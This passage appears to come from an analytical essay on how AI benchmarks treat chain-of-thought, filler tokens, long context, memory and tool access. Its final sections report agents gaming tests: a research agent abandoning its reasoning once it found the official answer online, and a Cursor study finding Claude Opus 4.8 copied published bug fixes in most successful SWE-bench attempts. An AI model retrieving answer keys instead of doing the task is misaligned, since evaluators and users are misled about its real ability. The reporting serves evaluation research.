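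This weakens the comparison with search. Turning off search shows whether the model knows a fact, but removing the chain of thought from a long calculation removes most of the calculation, so it shows little about how well the model reasons when allowed to write out its steps. It does show how much the model can work out in a single pass, which is worth measuring but is a narrower ability than reasoning.

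### A row of dots

A chain of thought gives a model more tokens to compute with and useful text to read back. Researchers separate these two effects by adding filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. The dots contain no information, so any improvement must come from the extra computation.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that two early models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler on common tests of mathematics and question answering. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to about 12 percentage points for small open models on MMLU and ARC. The gains were usually smaller in larger models, and too much of one type of filler, the blank token that engineers use for padding, severely hurt performance in most models.

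In late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt found that leading commercial models had begun to benefit from filler text, such as counting, without any special training. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, got 18% of questions right when it had to connect three facts without writing anything down, and 34% with 300 tokens of counting before the answer. The figures come from *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), which tested open models.

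Their own questions were short but needed more than one step. One asked for Mozart's age at death plus 93, and another for the last letter of the capital of an Indian state. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first without filler and then with it.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one fact and add a number | 54 → 72 | | |
| Recall two facts and add them | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 | 39 → 48 |
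| Recall a name and find its last letter | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 | |
| Solve a short chain of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 | 31 → 46 |

Filler made of dots, numbers or letters of the alphabet helped about equally, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help at all, which makes sense if the model uses the extra positions to work on a question it has already read. A large Qwen model improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition, so the effect isn't universal.

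Brauer and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. In DeepSeek V3, the intermediate results of the equations appeared in the same layer-by-layer order with or without filler, but with filler they were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler therefore looked more like the usual single pass with extra room than like a silent chain of thought.

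This agrees with theory. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal prove that blank tokens let a transformer solve every problem in TC⁰ and nothing beyond it. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) similarly concludes that such tokens make the computation wider without adding sequential steps. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), Svete, Merrill and colleagues find that this holds across many design variations, and that depth and numerical precision matter most. No number of dots would therefore help a model find the ball after enough swaps.

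Filler makes it harder to measure how well a model reasons without a chain of thought. DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of the equations when it answered immediately and 61% when a row of dots came before its answer. It wrote no reasoning in either case, and the dots added no information. Either figure could be called its unaided score, so a tester who reports one has to say how much filler came before the answer.

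### How to switch reasoning off

Limiting the length of the answer is the simplest way to restrict written-out reasoning, but it doesn't rule it out. A model that writes 32 tokens makes 32 forward passes, as Kurtulush acknowledges, and it can easily write out a short sum in that many tokens. The method suits models that write all their reasoning in the answer, so Kurtulush left out those with a separate, hidden reasoning phase.

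Testers can intervene more directly with an open model. Brauer and colleagues stopped Kimi K2.5 from reasoning by starting its reply with an empty reasoning section, so that it went straight to the answer. Instructions were less dependable. When the researchers told the model not to reason in words and showed it examples with filler, it produced the filler itself in only 71% of attempts. Outside testers of a commercial product may have only an instruction or a setting to use, and may be unable to see whether the system reasoned anyway.

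For some tasks, it hardly makes sense to test a model without written-out reasoning. A model can't write a computer program in one token, and each line it writes becomes input for the next, which is why Kurtulush had to allow 256 tokens for programming. Essays and proofs have the same problem, because the answer is itself a sequence of written steps.

With some newer designs, a ban on written reasoning would be easy to enforce but fairly pointless. A model can feed its internal numbers straight into the next pass instead of writing a word and reading it back, or it can run the same block of layers several times. Merrill and Sabharwal show that repeating layers more often for longer inputs lets a transformer with blank tokens solve problems outside TC⁰. He et al. add that a fixed number of repetitions wouldn't be enough. Few people would call a repeated layer an aid, since nothing leaves the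 model. But if testers banned only written steps, a model that looped internally could keep its extra computation, while one that reasoned in words would lose it.

### Mental arithmetic and pencil and paper

People also get sums wrong if they have to answer instantly. *Deep Learning for Physicists* gives the example of working out the price of an orange. Most of us would do this silently, in steps, and would probably get it wrong if we had no time to calculate.

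A model without a chain of thought is not much like a person doing mental arithmetic. The person can spend a minute silently working through many steps, while the model has to answer after one pass through its layers. If a test lets people think before they answer, it seems fair to give the model some equivalent, and for most current models that means letting it write out its reasoning.

But a chain of thought has advantages that silent thinking doesn't. A model can look back at the exact wording of a line it wrote thousands of tokens earlier, which no one can do in their head. For a long calculation, the better comparison is a person with pencil and paper. This difference doesn't matter in a mathematics exam, which normally allows rough paper, but it would matter a great deal in a test of mental arithmetic.

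A chain can be essential to an answer without resembling human thought, because the theorems of He and colleagues apply equally to a chain that no human could read. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether models reason the way people do.

Written steps are harder to defend in the list-reversing item that Hendrycks and colleagues use to test working memory. Someone who could write down each version of the list would hardly need working memory, so the LessWrong post's complaint seems justified there. Banning written steps would only partly fix the item, though, because the original list stays in the model's context window.

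## Whether long context and search can stand in for memory

Anything the assistant with the saved transcript seems to remember from last week has to be in its context window today, so it relies on the window much as a model reversing a list does. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that using the window this way takes a lot of computation and breaks down over days or weeks, and that search can't replace a memory that learns. Researchers have since tested parts of both claims.

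### What rereading costs

In a standard transformer, attention compares each token with every token before it, so a text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons each time attention runs over it. That is 50 million comparisons for 10,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million, so a text 100 times longer needs 10,000 times as many. Other parts of the computation grow only in proportion to the text's length, so total computation rises less steeply than the number of comparisons until the text gets very long.

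Suppose a user and an assistant exchange 10,000 tokens a day, and the harness pastes in the whole history once a day. After 100 days, the history fills a million-token window, and the model has processed about 50 million tokens in total. Engineers can avoid most of this reprocessing by saving intermediate results from earlier sessions, but attention still has to compare each new token with everything they saved. Some newer models replace much of their attention with a mechanism that takes less computation and keeps a summary of fixed size, but that summary can't preserve every detail of a growing history.

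### How accuracy changes as the window fills

A model may accept a million tokens and still make poor use of them. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts ranging from about 8,000 to a million tokens. Models' overall scores for the full range were on average 24.3% lower than their scores for lengths up to 128,000 tokens. The drop was 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning.

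The losses depended heavily on the task. The table gives scores out of 100 for two of the models.

| Model and task | Up to 128,000 tokens | Up to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, finding eight linked items hidden in a text | 88 | 47 |
| GPT-5.2, finding the passages that answer a question | 75 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finding eight linked items hidden in a text | 85 | 50 |

These scores are averages over all lengths up to the limit. Texts longer than 512,000 tokens make up about half the weight in the right-hand column, and accuracy at a full million tokens is probably lower than the average. Both models still averaged about 98 on a test of classifying new items by following examples in the prompt.

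Some of the loss occurred because the researchers cut out the middle of any text that was too long for a model's context window, so models with smaller windows received less of the material. A bigger window would fix that problem, but it wouldn't help a model that misses information already in its window.

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on 12 tasks to see what they can do with a long text besides find things in it. Six tasks require a model to track something that keeps changing, such as a ball under shuffled cups, piles of coins or files of computer code. The other six require it to learn a pattern from many examples, such as a chess player's style, and predict something new.

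At 512,000 tokens, leading models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 scored close to the maximum on recall. But on the tasks involving cups, coins and a simulated stock market, they often did no better than a naive strategy such as guessing. A longer text contains more examples of a pattern, so the pattern should be easier to learn. Some models improved at moderate lengths, but most then got worse. Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, scores on the new tasks fell by up to 80%.

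Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code for the tracking tasks and gave reasoning models about 16,000 extra tokens for thinking. That isn't much for a game with thousands of swaps, since restating every swap takes about as many tokens as the original text. One Qwen model ran out of tokens doing this. Raising the limit to 32,000 tokens didn't help the open models, though that may still have been too few. An agent with a code interpreter could probably solve the cup game easily, so the poor scores show what the models can do with the text alone.

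*LEAPS* and *ATLAS* used different recall tests, which may explain why *LEAPS* reports high recall scores and *ATLAS* reports steep losses. Huang and colleagues chose a difficult version, with eight linked items to find, because leading models were already doing too well on some older tests. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) supports this explanation. On texts of 128,000 tokens or more, models such as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did well on several basic tasks, but their scores dropped sharply as the researchers made the tasks harder. How well a long context window works can therefore depend heavily on the task.

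The tracking tasks reveal more about memory than simple recall does, because a useful memory often has to hold what is true now, and a transcript only records what people said. Suppose the user says in March that her mother can't have salt, in April that a little is fine, and in May that the doctor has lifted the restriction. All three statements are in the transcript, but in every session the assistant has to find them again and work out which one applies.

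The number of separate items in the input also matters. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), every model did worse as the number of items grew, and none succeeded more than 40% of the time with 1,000 items or more. After less than three years of daily use, an assistant would have 1,000 conversations to go through.

### What a database can and can't supply

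Search avoids most of the computation that a full context window requires, because software picks out a few relevant passages and the model reads only those. A strong theoretical argument also supports it.

A model's weights can store only a limited amount of knowledge. *KARLA* (2026) cites estimates of about 2 bits per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights). For example, recording which of 200 countries each of 1,000 people comes from takes 1,000 × log₂ 200, or about 7,600 bits, which would need about 3,800 parameters. Ten times as many people would need ten times as many parameters.

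Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* that, to recall facts from its weights alone, a model needs a number of parameters at least proportional to the number of facts. With a suitable database, it only has to learn to write queries, so a model of fixed size can recall facts about any number of people. A later version of the paper is titled *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*. *T1* (2025) similarly argues that a model with a tool for checking sums doesn't need to memorize a table of them.

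The experiments agree with the theorem. Odonnat (2026), in a talk with the same title, describes very small models that learned made-up facts, such as a person's birthplace. When the models had to memorize the facts, the model size needed for 95% recall grew in proportion to the number of facts. When they could query a database, the required size stopped growing after a certain point. With few facts, even the models trained to use the database tended to memorize the answers. They learned to write queries that also worked on new databases only when there were more facts.

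Storage capacity may not be the main obstacle to memory in a personal assistant. Fifty years of conversation at 10,000 tokens a day comes to about 0.7 gigabytes of plain text. At an estimated 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 2 gigabytes, although its original training has already used much of that space.

Forgetting is probably the bigger problem. Odonnat reports that when the researchers trained facts into existing models of up to 8 billion parameters, the models got worse at HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Models trained to use a database instead kept their earlier abilities and needed far fewer training steps. This is a difficulty for Hendrycks and colleagues, who want a memory that keeps adjusting the model's weights. If each week's conversations slightly damaged its general abilities, a company might reasonably prefer to keep transcripts instead.

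However, looking up a birthplace is an easy case, because the question names both the person and the fact required. When the user asks for a dinner recipe for her mother, the request doesn't mention an operation or salt, so the assistant has to suspect that there is something to look up. If the software searches for old conversations about dinner, it may miss the one about the hospital. The theorem assumes that the database holds the right answer and that the model can write the right query, but writing that query is the hard part in this example.

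The right documents don't guarantee a truthful answer either. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents in their context windows. When the text grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median fall in accuracy was 10.4 percentage points. Models also made up more answers about things the documents never mentioned. The rate rose from 42% to 54% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 3% to 12% for GLM 4.5 Air. The large difference between the two models suggests that testers can still detect a tendency to make things up when documents are supplied, if they ask about something the documents leave out.

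A model that knows too little without looking things up may also be at a disadvantage. *Augmented Language Models* (2023), a survey of models that use tools, says that some calculations require a tool, but that memorization can be desirable and is closely connected to reasoning. Someone who has never heard of the Congress of Vienna is unlikely to think of searching for it when asked about modern borders. Hendrycks and colleagues make little use of this argument, though it seems stronger than their complaint that search only retrieves facts.

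### A fact that stops being true

*Engram Injection* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) compares long context and search with LoRA adapters, the small sets of extra weights that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest as a possible form of real memory. The tests used a model with 3 billion parameters and made-up facts that change over time, such as a user's preference switching from Boston to Seattle. With an adapter, the model received only the question and a numerical clock signal. Without one, the same model also received dated records as text, either the full history or four records retrieved by software.

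In an early test, the adapter recalled 92 out of 100 facts. Giving the right answer for a particular day, before or after a change, was harder. The table shows the results of one comparison, with 75 pairs of questions.

| What the model had | Right before the change | Right after the change | Right both times | Average prompt, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 31% | 87% | 25% | 3,087 |
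| Full history, without records from after the day in question | 89% | 92% | 89% | 1,718 |
| Four retrieved records | 11% | 89% | 9% | 148 |
| Four retrieved records, none from after the day in question | 88% | 92% | 88% | 146 |
| Adapter with clock signal | 81% | 41% | 33% | 6 |

The text-based systems often got the earlier value wrong, presumably because they gave the newest one. They did well once a simple filter in the harness had removed the later records, so a good part of what looked like memory for dates came from that filter.

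The adapter's results in this table call for caution because the test used a setting that its training hadn't fully covered. Siavoshian and colleagues corrected this in a second comparison and also asked about a seven-day interval that they had kept out of the training data. This time the adapter got none of the 62 pairs right, while the full history got 59 and retrieval got all 62. The two tests scored answers differently, so their numbers can't be compared directly.

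The adapters had looked much better on a test that only checked whether they gave the new value a higher probability than the old one. After the change, they did so in about 95% of 100 cases. But choosing between two given answers is much easier than producing the right one on an unfamiliar date. The test also used dates from training, and a numerical tag for the order of the facts may have helped.

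The adapter had learned the facts but not when to use them, a problem the database didn't have. This is evidence against assuming that storing information in the weights automatically makes for a better memory. But the result comes from a single small model with one way of representing time, so it doesn't show that adapters can't handle changing facts.

### Days and weeks

The claim that long context "fails to scale" over days or weeks is largely correct for a harness that pastes everything into the context. In the example above, 100 days of ordinary conversation fill the largest window that Huang and colleagues tested. An agent that reads documents and runs programs all day would fill it much sooner, and its accuracy would probably drop before the window was full.

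Few developers of long-running agents would use such a harness, though. A harness can instead summarize the earlier history, which engineers call compaction. Some models finished the 20-hour simulated attack in AISI's tests with the help of such summaries, so a model with no lasting memory can work well beyond the limits of its window. Hendrycks and colleagues' claim now looks too pessimistic if it means that no workaround could support a long task. But 20 hours of a human expert's time is only about half a working week, and an attack on a network leaves visible results that an agent can check if its notes are incomplete.

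Repeated summarizing may lose more of the original details with each round. If each summary keeps 95% of the details that will matter later, and the losses are independent, about 36% of those details are left after 20 rounds (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). A real harness could do better by keeping important facts in a separate file that it never summarizes. But the model would still have to judge which facts are important, and a remark about salt may not seem important in a conversation about a hospital bill.

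Memory tests don't yet show what happens over weeks. Siavoshian and colleagues mention two, LongMemEval and LoCoMo, which use questions about long histories of interaction. Huang and colleagues also include a memory test, in which the tested model answers questions about long conversations written by language models. A good score shows that a model can use a record of the past when given one, but not that it gets better at a job by doing it.

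*Self-Keyed In-Parameter Memorization for External Memory-Free Dialogue Recall in Frozen Language Models* (2026) describes a method closer to the kind of memory that Hendrycks and colleagues want. The researchers took facts that users had mentioned in conversation, wrote them into the parameters of five open models, and asked the models about them without supplying the conversation. They tested up to 32 facts at a time, which a person could easily mention in an afternoon, so the results are little evidence of how the method would handle a month of work.

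For jobs that last weeks, the original claim remains plausible but unproven. Todd rates AI poorly at jobs longer than a couple of days, which fits the claim, although he didn't blame memory alone. A proper test would run the same agent on the same long job with several kinds of memory and with none.

### Why an adapter would count and a database wouldn't

An adapter is a file of numbers, and those that Siavoshian and colleagues trained were about 40 megabytes each. A company could keep one for every customer and load it at the start of a session, as a harness loads a memory file. Hendrycks and colleagues would accept the adapter, but not the database, as a possible form of long-term memory, and that distinction needs a better justification than where the information is stored.

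Their reason is that they want a memory that incorporates experience and supports "genuine learning", and they say that RAG's core function is still to retrieve facts. But their storage test doesn't check for this difference directly. It bans external tools, so it rules out a database and allows an adapter before anyone has seen an answer. The durable-learning index in *From Checklists to Clusters* has the same problem, because the tester must first decide whether the adapter is part of the model.

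Some designs are hard to place on either side. Siavoshian and colleagues also built a bank of small, separate memory units, each with a key that represents its subject. The software compares a new question with the keys and activates the units that match best. This works much like RAG, but it retrieves weights instead of text. The units can also be deleted like database records. When the researchers removed one set, recall of the facts stored in it fell from 98% to 1%, while recall of the others stayed at 97%. *KARLA* describes KBLaM, a system that starts with a database instead. It turns the database's entries into numbers that the model uses internally, and engineers can update the entries without retraining the model.

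A behavioural test would have to look for something that storing facts alone can't achieve, such as learning a lesson that isn't in any single record. Suppose a user rejects 200 recipes over several months and never says why, but most of them are sour. A system that has learned from this should avoid suggesting a sour dish next time. One that retrieves four old conversations might see a lemon tart, a vinegar salad and two dishes the user disliked for other reasons, and miss the pattern.

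A researcher could run the test by increasing the number of past experiences from 10 to 1,000 while letting the system read only four records for each question, with every question about a new case. If the answers kept improving, the system would be using something it had built up from many experiences. The researcher would also give the same system another user's history, to check that the improvement came from the first user's tastes and not from general knowledge about food. Testing older abilities would show whether the new learning had damaged them, as it did in Odonnat's experiments.

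A database could pass this test. After every hundred conversations, the model could review them and write a note saying that the user dislikes sour food. Later sessions would need only that note. The model's behaviour would improve with experience even though its weights stayed the same. But an adapter could fail the test by memorizing 200 separate rejections. Siavoshian and colleagues tested only the recall and updating of individual facts, so their results don't show which would happen.

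Hendrycks and colleagues could fairly reply that notes capture only what a model can put into words. People's notes have the same limitation. A nurse also gets better at noticing when a patient looks unwell, and would keep much of that skill if she lost her notebook. A harder version of the test could use something difficult to describe, such as the chess players' styles in *LEAPS*. If a model with an adapter trained on a player's games predicted new moves better than the same model using its own notes on those games, that would be good evidence for a kind of learning that notes can't easily replace.

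The original paper already has the beginnings of such a test, since its section on memory storage includes the ability to apply a user's preferences "consistently and unprompted over time". Testers could make this item stricter by asking questions that don't resemble the conversation in which the preference came up. An assistant whose database found the note about salt only when someone mentioned salt would then fail. To pass, the assistant would have to leave salt out of the dinner recipe without a reminder, but it could keep the information anywhere.

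## What scores with and without tools show

Search engines and code interpreters are easier to switch off for a test than an assistant's memory, which may sit in its files, its prompt or its weights. Researchers can therefore give a model the same test with and without these tools. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. The model scored 25.4% without web access and 38.6% with it. The paper also says that Grok 4 Heavy reached 44.4%, "nearly doubling the original score". But Heavy is a different version of the product, so only the gain of about 13 points compares the same model with and without web access.

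### What a gap can mean

Those 13 points don't show what Grok 4 was missing. A tool can supply a skill the model lacks, save it effort, or look up facts, and the scores may be the same in each case.

A model that multiplies 20-digit numbers correctly only with a code interpreter may be unable to do long multiplication, or it may be able to but run out of tokens before it finishes. A tester could raise the token limit and try again without the interpreter. If the model then scores as well as it did before, the interpreter was mostly saving tokens. When the tool is a search engine instead, the tester has to check the log to see whether the model found background information or the answer itself.

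*Dissecting Tool-Integrated Reasoning* reports that models reason more efficiently with tools and waste less reasoning on problems they have already worked out. However, *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that tools raised scores by up to 19.3 percentage points while making the reasoning shallower, even when the final answers were right. The more often a model called its tool, the less coherent its reasoning became. Scores on a test of reasoning could therefore rise while the reasoning gets worse.

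A tool can also raise a model's average score without helping on most questions. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined six models that could use tools to inspect images, on five benchmarks. In many runs, the model called a tool but made no real use of the result. Most of the improvement came from the minority of runs in which the model called the tool sensibly and used the result.

### Too many moves to write down

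The best-known dispute about tools in testing began with the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and moves the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. That is 127 moves for seven disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

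In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to models that write out long chains of thought, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models had no tools and had to list every move. They did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks.

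Shojaee and colleagues were also surprised that a model wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which it failed, although it had plenty of tokens left. Another surprise was that the models still failed at about the same size when the prompt included the method for solving the puzzle. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that carry over to harder cases.

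In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the test had mistaken limits on output length for failures of reasoning. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 15 disks takes roughly 330,000 tokens, and the Apple researchers had set a limit of 64,000 for Claude and DeepSeek. No model could list the moves for more than 12 or 13 disks within that limit. Lawsen also found that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs of people can't cross under the puzzle's rules in a boat that holds three. The test had still given the models zero on those puzzles.

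Lawsen then asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran few trials and gave no exact success rate.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped towers of more than 12 disks and river crossings with six or more pairs. They kept their main conclusion, and their argument about the output limit is stronger than Lawsen's. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate, but the models typically made their first illegal or wrong move at around move 40. In *BeyondBench* (2025), a small Qwen model attempting seven disks similarly went wrong at move 23 of 127. The river-crossing results also collapsed at three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves.

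Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the token limit and suggests that models cut their answers short to avoid writing too much. That could explain why a list of moves is unfinished, but not why it has a mistake at move 40.

### Small mistakes in a long answer

A model could fail these puzzles without being bad at reasoning, because the chance of a mistake grows with the number of moves. If it got each move right 99% of the time, it would solve five disks (31 moves) about 73% of the time, since 0.99³¹ ≈ 0.73. It would solve eight disks only about 8% of the time, and ten disks almost never. On a graph, this would look like a sudden collapse, even though the model's accuracy on each move stayed the same.

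Shojaee and colleagues tested whether slips can come from the randomness in how a model picks its next token. When they removed that randomness, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse, solving none of the eight-disk puzzles instead of 18%. But a model can make mistakes without randomness, so this doesn't rule out slips in general. A better reason to doubt a constant slip rate is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks and after move 100 with 10.

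Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose that the chance of a mistake at each step rises as the answer gets longer. They tested 12 models on puzzles that require rearranging items through a series of exact steps. In their fitted model for GPT-4o, the chance of a mistake starts at about 2% per step and grows by 0.1 percentage points with each step. This implies a success rate of about 78% on 10-step puzzles and about 34% on 30-step puzzles, which matches what they observed. The 12 models scored between 17% and 42% with written reasoning alone, and between 76% and 94% with tools.

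Guo and colleagues attribute the mistakes to the way transformers spread their attention over a growing text. Further training on solutions of the ideal length added less than three points, which they take as a sign of a built-in limit. The result is suggestive, but they tried only one training method, and others might still work. They also estimated the slip rates from overall scores rather than measuring them at each step.

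### When the models could write code

In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) repeated the Apple puzzles with a Python interpreter. They tested DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3, which answer without long reasoning, and the reasoning versions of both. The table shows how many of five attempts succeeded without and with Python. In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks. In Checker Jumping, it swaps rows of red and blue checkers by sliding and jumping.

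| Puzzle | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3 Thinking (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 7 disks | 4 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 0 → 5 | 0 → 5 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 13 disks | 0 → 5 | 0 → 5 | 0 → 5 | 0 → 5 |
| Blocks World, 3 blocks | 4 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 5 → 2 | 5 → 5 |
| Blocks World, 13 blocks | 0 → 1 | 0 → 5 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 5 |
| Checker Jumping, 3 of each colour | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

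With Python, every model could solve the Tower of Hanoi easily. Success rates no longer depended on the size of the puzzle, because a correct program works for any number of disks.

Blocks World is more informative. Only the reasoning models reliably wrote a correct program for it. The other two models did worse on three blocks with Python than without it, so the small puzzles alone would suggest that the tool was harmful. The interpreter ran whatever program a model wrote, but the model still had to understand the puzzle well enough to write a good one.

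No model solved Checker Jumping at any size from three checkers of each colour upwards, with or without Python. The smallest version takes only 15 moves, and a simple program that tries every possible sequence would solve it quickly. So in the runs with Python, either the models wrote bad programs or something went wrong in how the test ran or scored them. Song and colleagues instead take the failures to mean that some reasoning problems remain out of reach even with tools.

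(The river-crossing results are best ignored. DeepSeek-R1 with Python supposedly solved four out of five puzzles at every size up to 13 pairs. Song and colleagues say they kept Apple's boat sizes, in which case the larger puzzles have no solution.)

Other tools did little for the Tower of Hanoi. Song and colleagues also gave the models a scratchpad, which let them save their progress and spread the answer over as many as five replies. No model solved the puzzle with nine or more disks this way, which is further evidence that the output limit wasn't the main problem. The scratchpad did help DeepSeek-R1 with Blocks World. Without it, the model solved no puzzles with 11 blocks, and with it, the model solved four out of five.

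In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) gave models a tool that simulated the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The model chose one move at a time, and the software carried out legal moves, blocked illegal ones and reported where the disks were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 began to fail on puzzles with fewer disks when they used this tool than when they had to write the whole solution at once. They tended to return to positions they had already visited and repeat the same bad moves.

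So keeping track of the disks can't have been the only difficulty. Su and colleagues suggest that a model writing the full solution may partly recite one from its training data, and that reciting is harder when it gives one move at a time. Their evidence is thin, since they tested two models on one puzzle and ran each test once.

### Knowing a method and carrying it out

Shojaee and colleagues banned tools for the same reason a mathematics teacher bans software in an integration exam. They write that access to tools makes AI systems more helpful but "does not improve their reasoning".

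The results show that the models tested in 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a long series of exact steps in writing, even with instructions. That is a real weakness, and a score with Python switched on would have hidden it. The results don't show that the models failed to understand the puzzle, or that later models must have the same limit.

They also ask how a model that can't reliably follow a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. In Song and colleagues' tests, models that never solved the nine-disk Tower of Hanoi by hand wrote a correct program for it every time. But writing this program is a standard exercise for beginners, and Shojaee and colleagues point out that models have probably seen it in training. A puzzle with no published solution would test their argument more fairly.

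Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, side with Lawsen and blame the collapse on a test that allowed text but no tools. They are right that the test is weak evidence of what a system could do with an interpreter. But the success of the programs doesn't show that the models could have listed the moves themselves, since even a programmer who knows exactly how to solve the puzzle might lose her place at move 40.

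Whether Python counts as a contortion here depends on how serious the missing ability is. A careful adult with a physical set of pegs could probably make the 255 moves that eight disks require, so a model's failure at eight disks looks like a serious gap. Fifteen disks would take her about nine hours at one move per second, so it would be reasonable for her to write a program instead.

### When search finds the answer key

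A model using Python still has to work out what the program should do, but a search engine can return the answer to the test question, because people copy old exam questions and public benchmarks onto websites. Wang and colleagues call this search-time contamination. They measured it by running Tongyi DeepResearch, an AI agent that searches the web over many steps, on six sets of medical questions. They also searched its logs for pages that contained both the question and the correct answer.

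| Test | Search off | Search on | Gain, in points | Questions for which the agent found the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 14.9 | 24.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 12.2 | 0.9% |
| HLE (149 questions) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 9.4 | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0 | 3.0% |
| MMLU (medical questions) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 2.9 | 7.7% |
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.3 | 2.7% |

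The last two columns give a rough upper limit on how much of each gain came from copied answers. On MedMCQA, the agent found the answers to almost a quarter of the questions, more than enough to account for a gain of 14.9 points. On MedXpertQA, it gained nearly as much but found hardly any answers, so most of that improvement must have come from something else, presumably ordinary medical information. Someone who saw only the gains would think search had helped in much the same way on both tests.

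The limit is rough because the detection software misses some cases. On Medbullets, it caught 83% of those that human checkers found.

When the agent found the answer to a question, it was right more than 95% of the time in MedQA, MedMCQA and MMLU, and 73% of the time in the much harder MedXpertQA. In one example, it had been reasoning towards a different answer but abandoned that reasoning as soon as it found the official answer. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions.

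Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on HLE. There, the agent scored 24.8% on all questions and 20.8% on those for which the search results contained no links to likely sources of benchmark material, a difference that matches their estimate. This comparison measures contamination only if the two groups of questions are equally hard, which they assume. But on MedQA the agent did worse when such links appeared, at 88.0% compared with 92.8%. Contamination is unlikely to have lowered its score. The agent probably searched more on hard questions and so found more of these links.

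### A coding score with the web closed off

In July 2026 the technology website Geeky Gadgets reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had lost 14% of its score on a coding benchmark under stricter conditions. The site credited the company Better Stack, but the number appears to come from Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a research post from Cursor, which makes AI coding software.

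The benchmark was SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether an agent can fix real bugs in public software projects. People have already fixed these bugs, so the corrected code is often available online. Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting scored 87.1% under standard conditions and 73.0% under Cursor's, a drop of 14.1 percentage points.

Cursor left the agent its usual programming tools but removed each project's history, which sometimes contained the later fix, and blocked the Internet except for approved sources of software packages. The lower score therefore shows what the agent could do with those tools when it couldn't easily find the published solution. It is not a "no tools" score in the sense that Shojaee and colleagues would use.

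Losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation, could explain some of the drop. It seems to explain only a small part, because the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under the same restrictions.

Cursor also had an AI auditor read the logs of 731 attempts by Opus 4.8. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. If that share applies to the 87.1% of tasks Opus solved, it copied the solution to about 55% of all the tasks. Its score fell by only 14 points when copying became difficult, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those bugs without the published fix and had looked up the answers because that was easier. Web access made up for an ability the model lacked only on the remaining quarter.

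The restrictions also changed how the models compared. On the related SWE-bench Multilingual, with both models at their highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points under standard conditions and by 6 under strict ones. More than half of the apparent progress between the two versions disappeared. The GPT models that Cursor tested generally had smaller gaps between their standard and strict scores.

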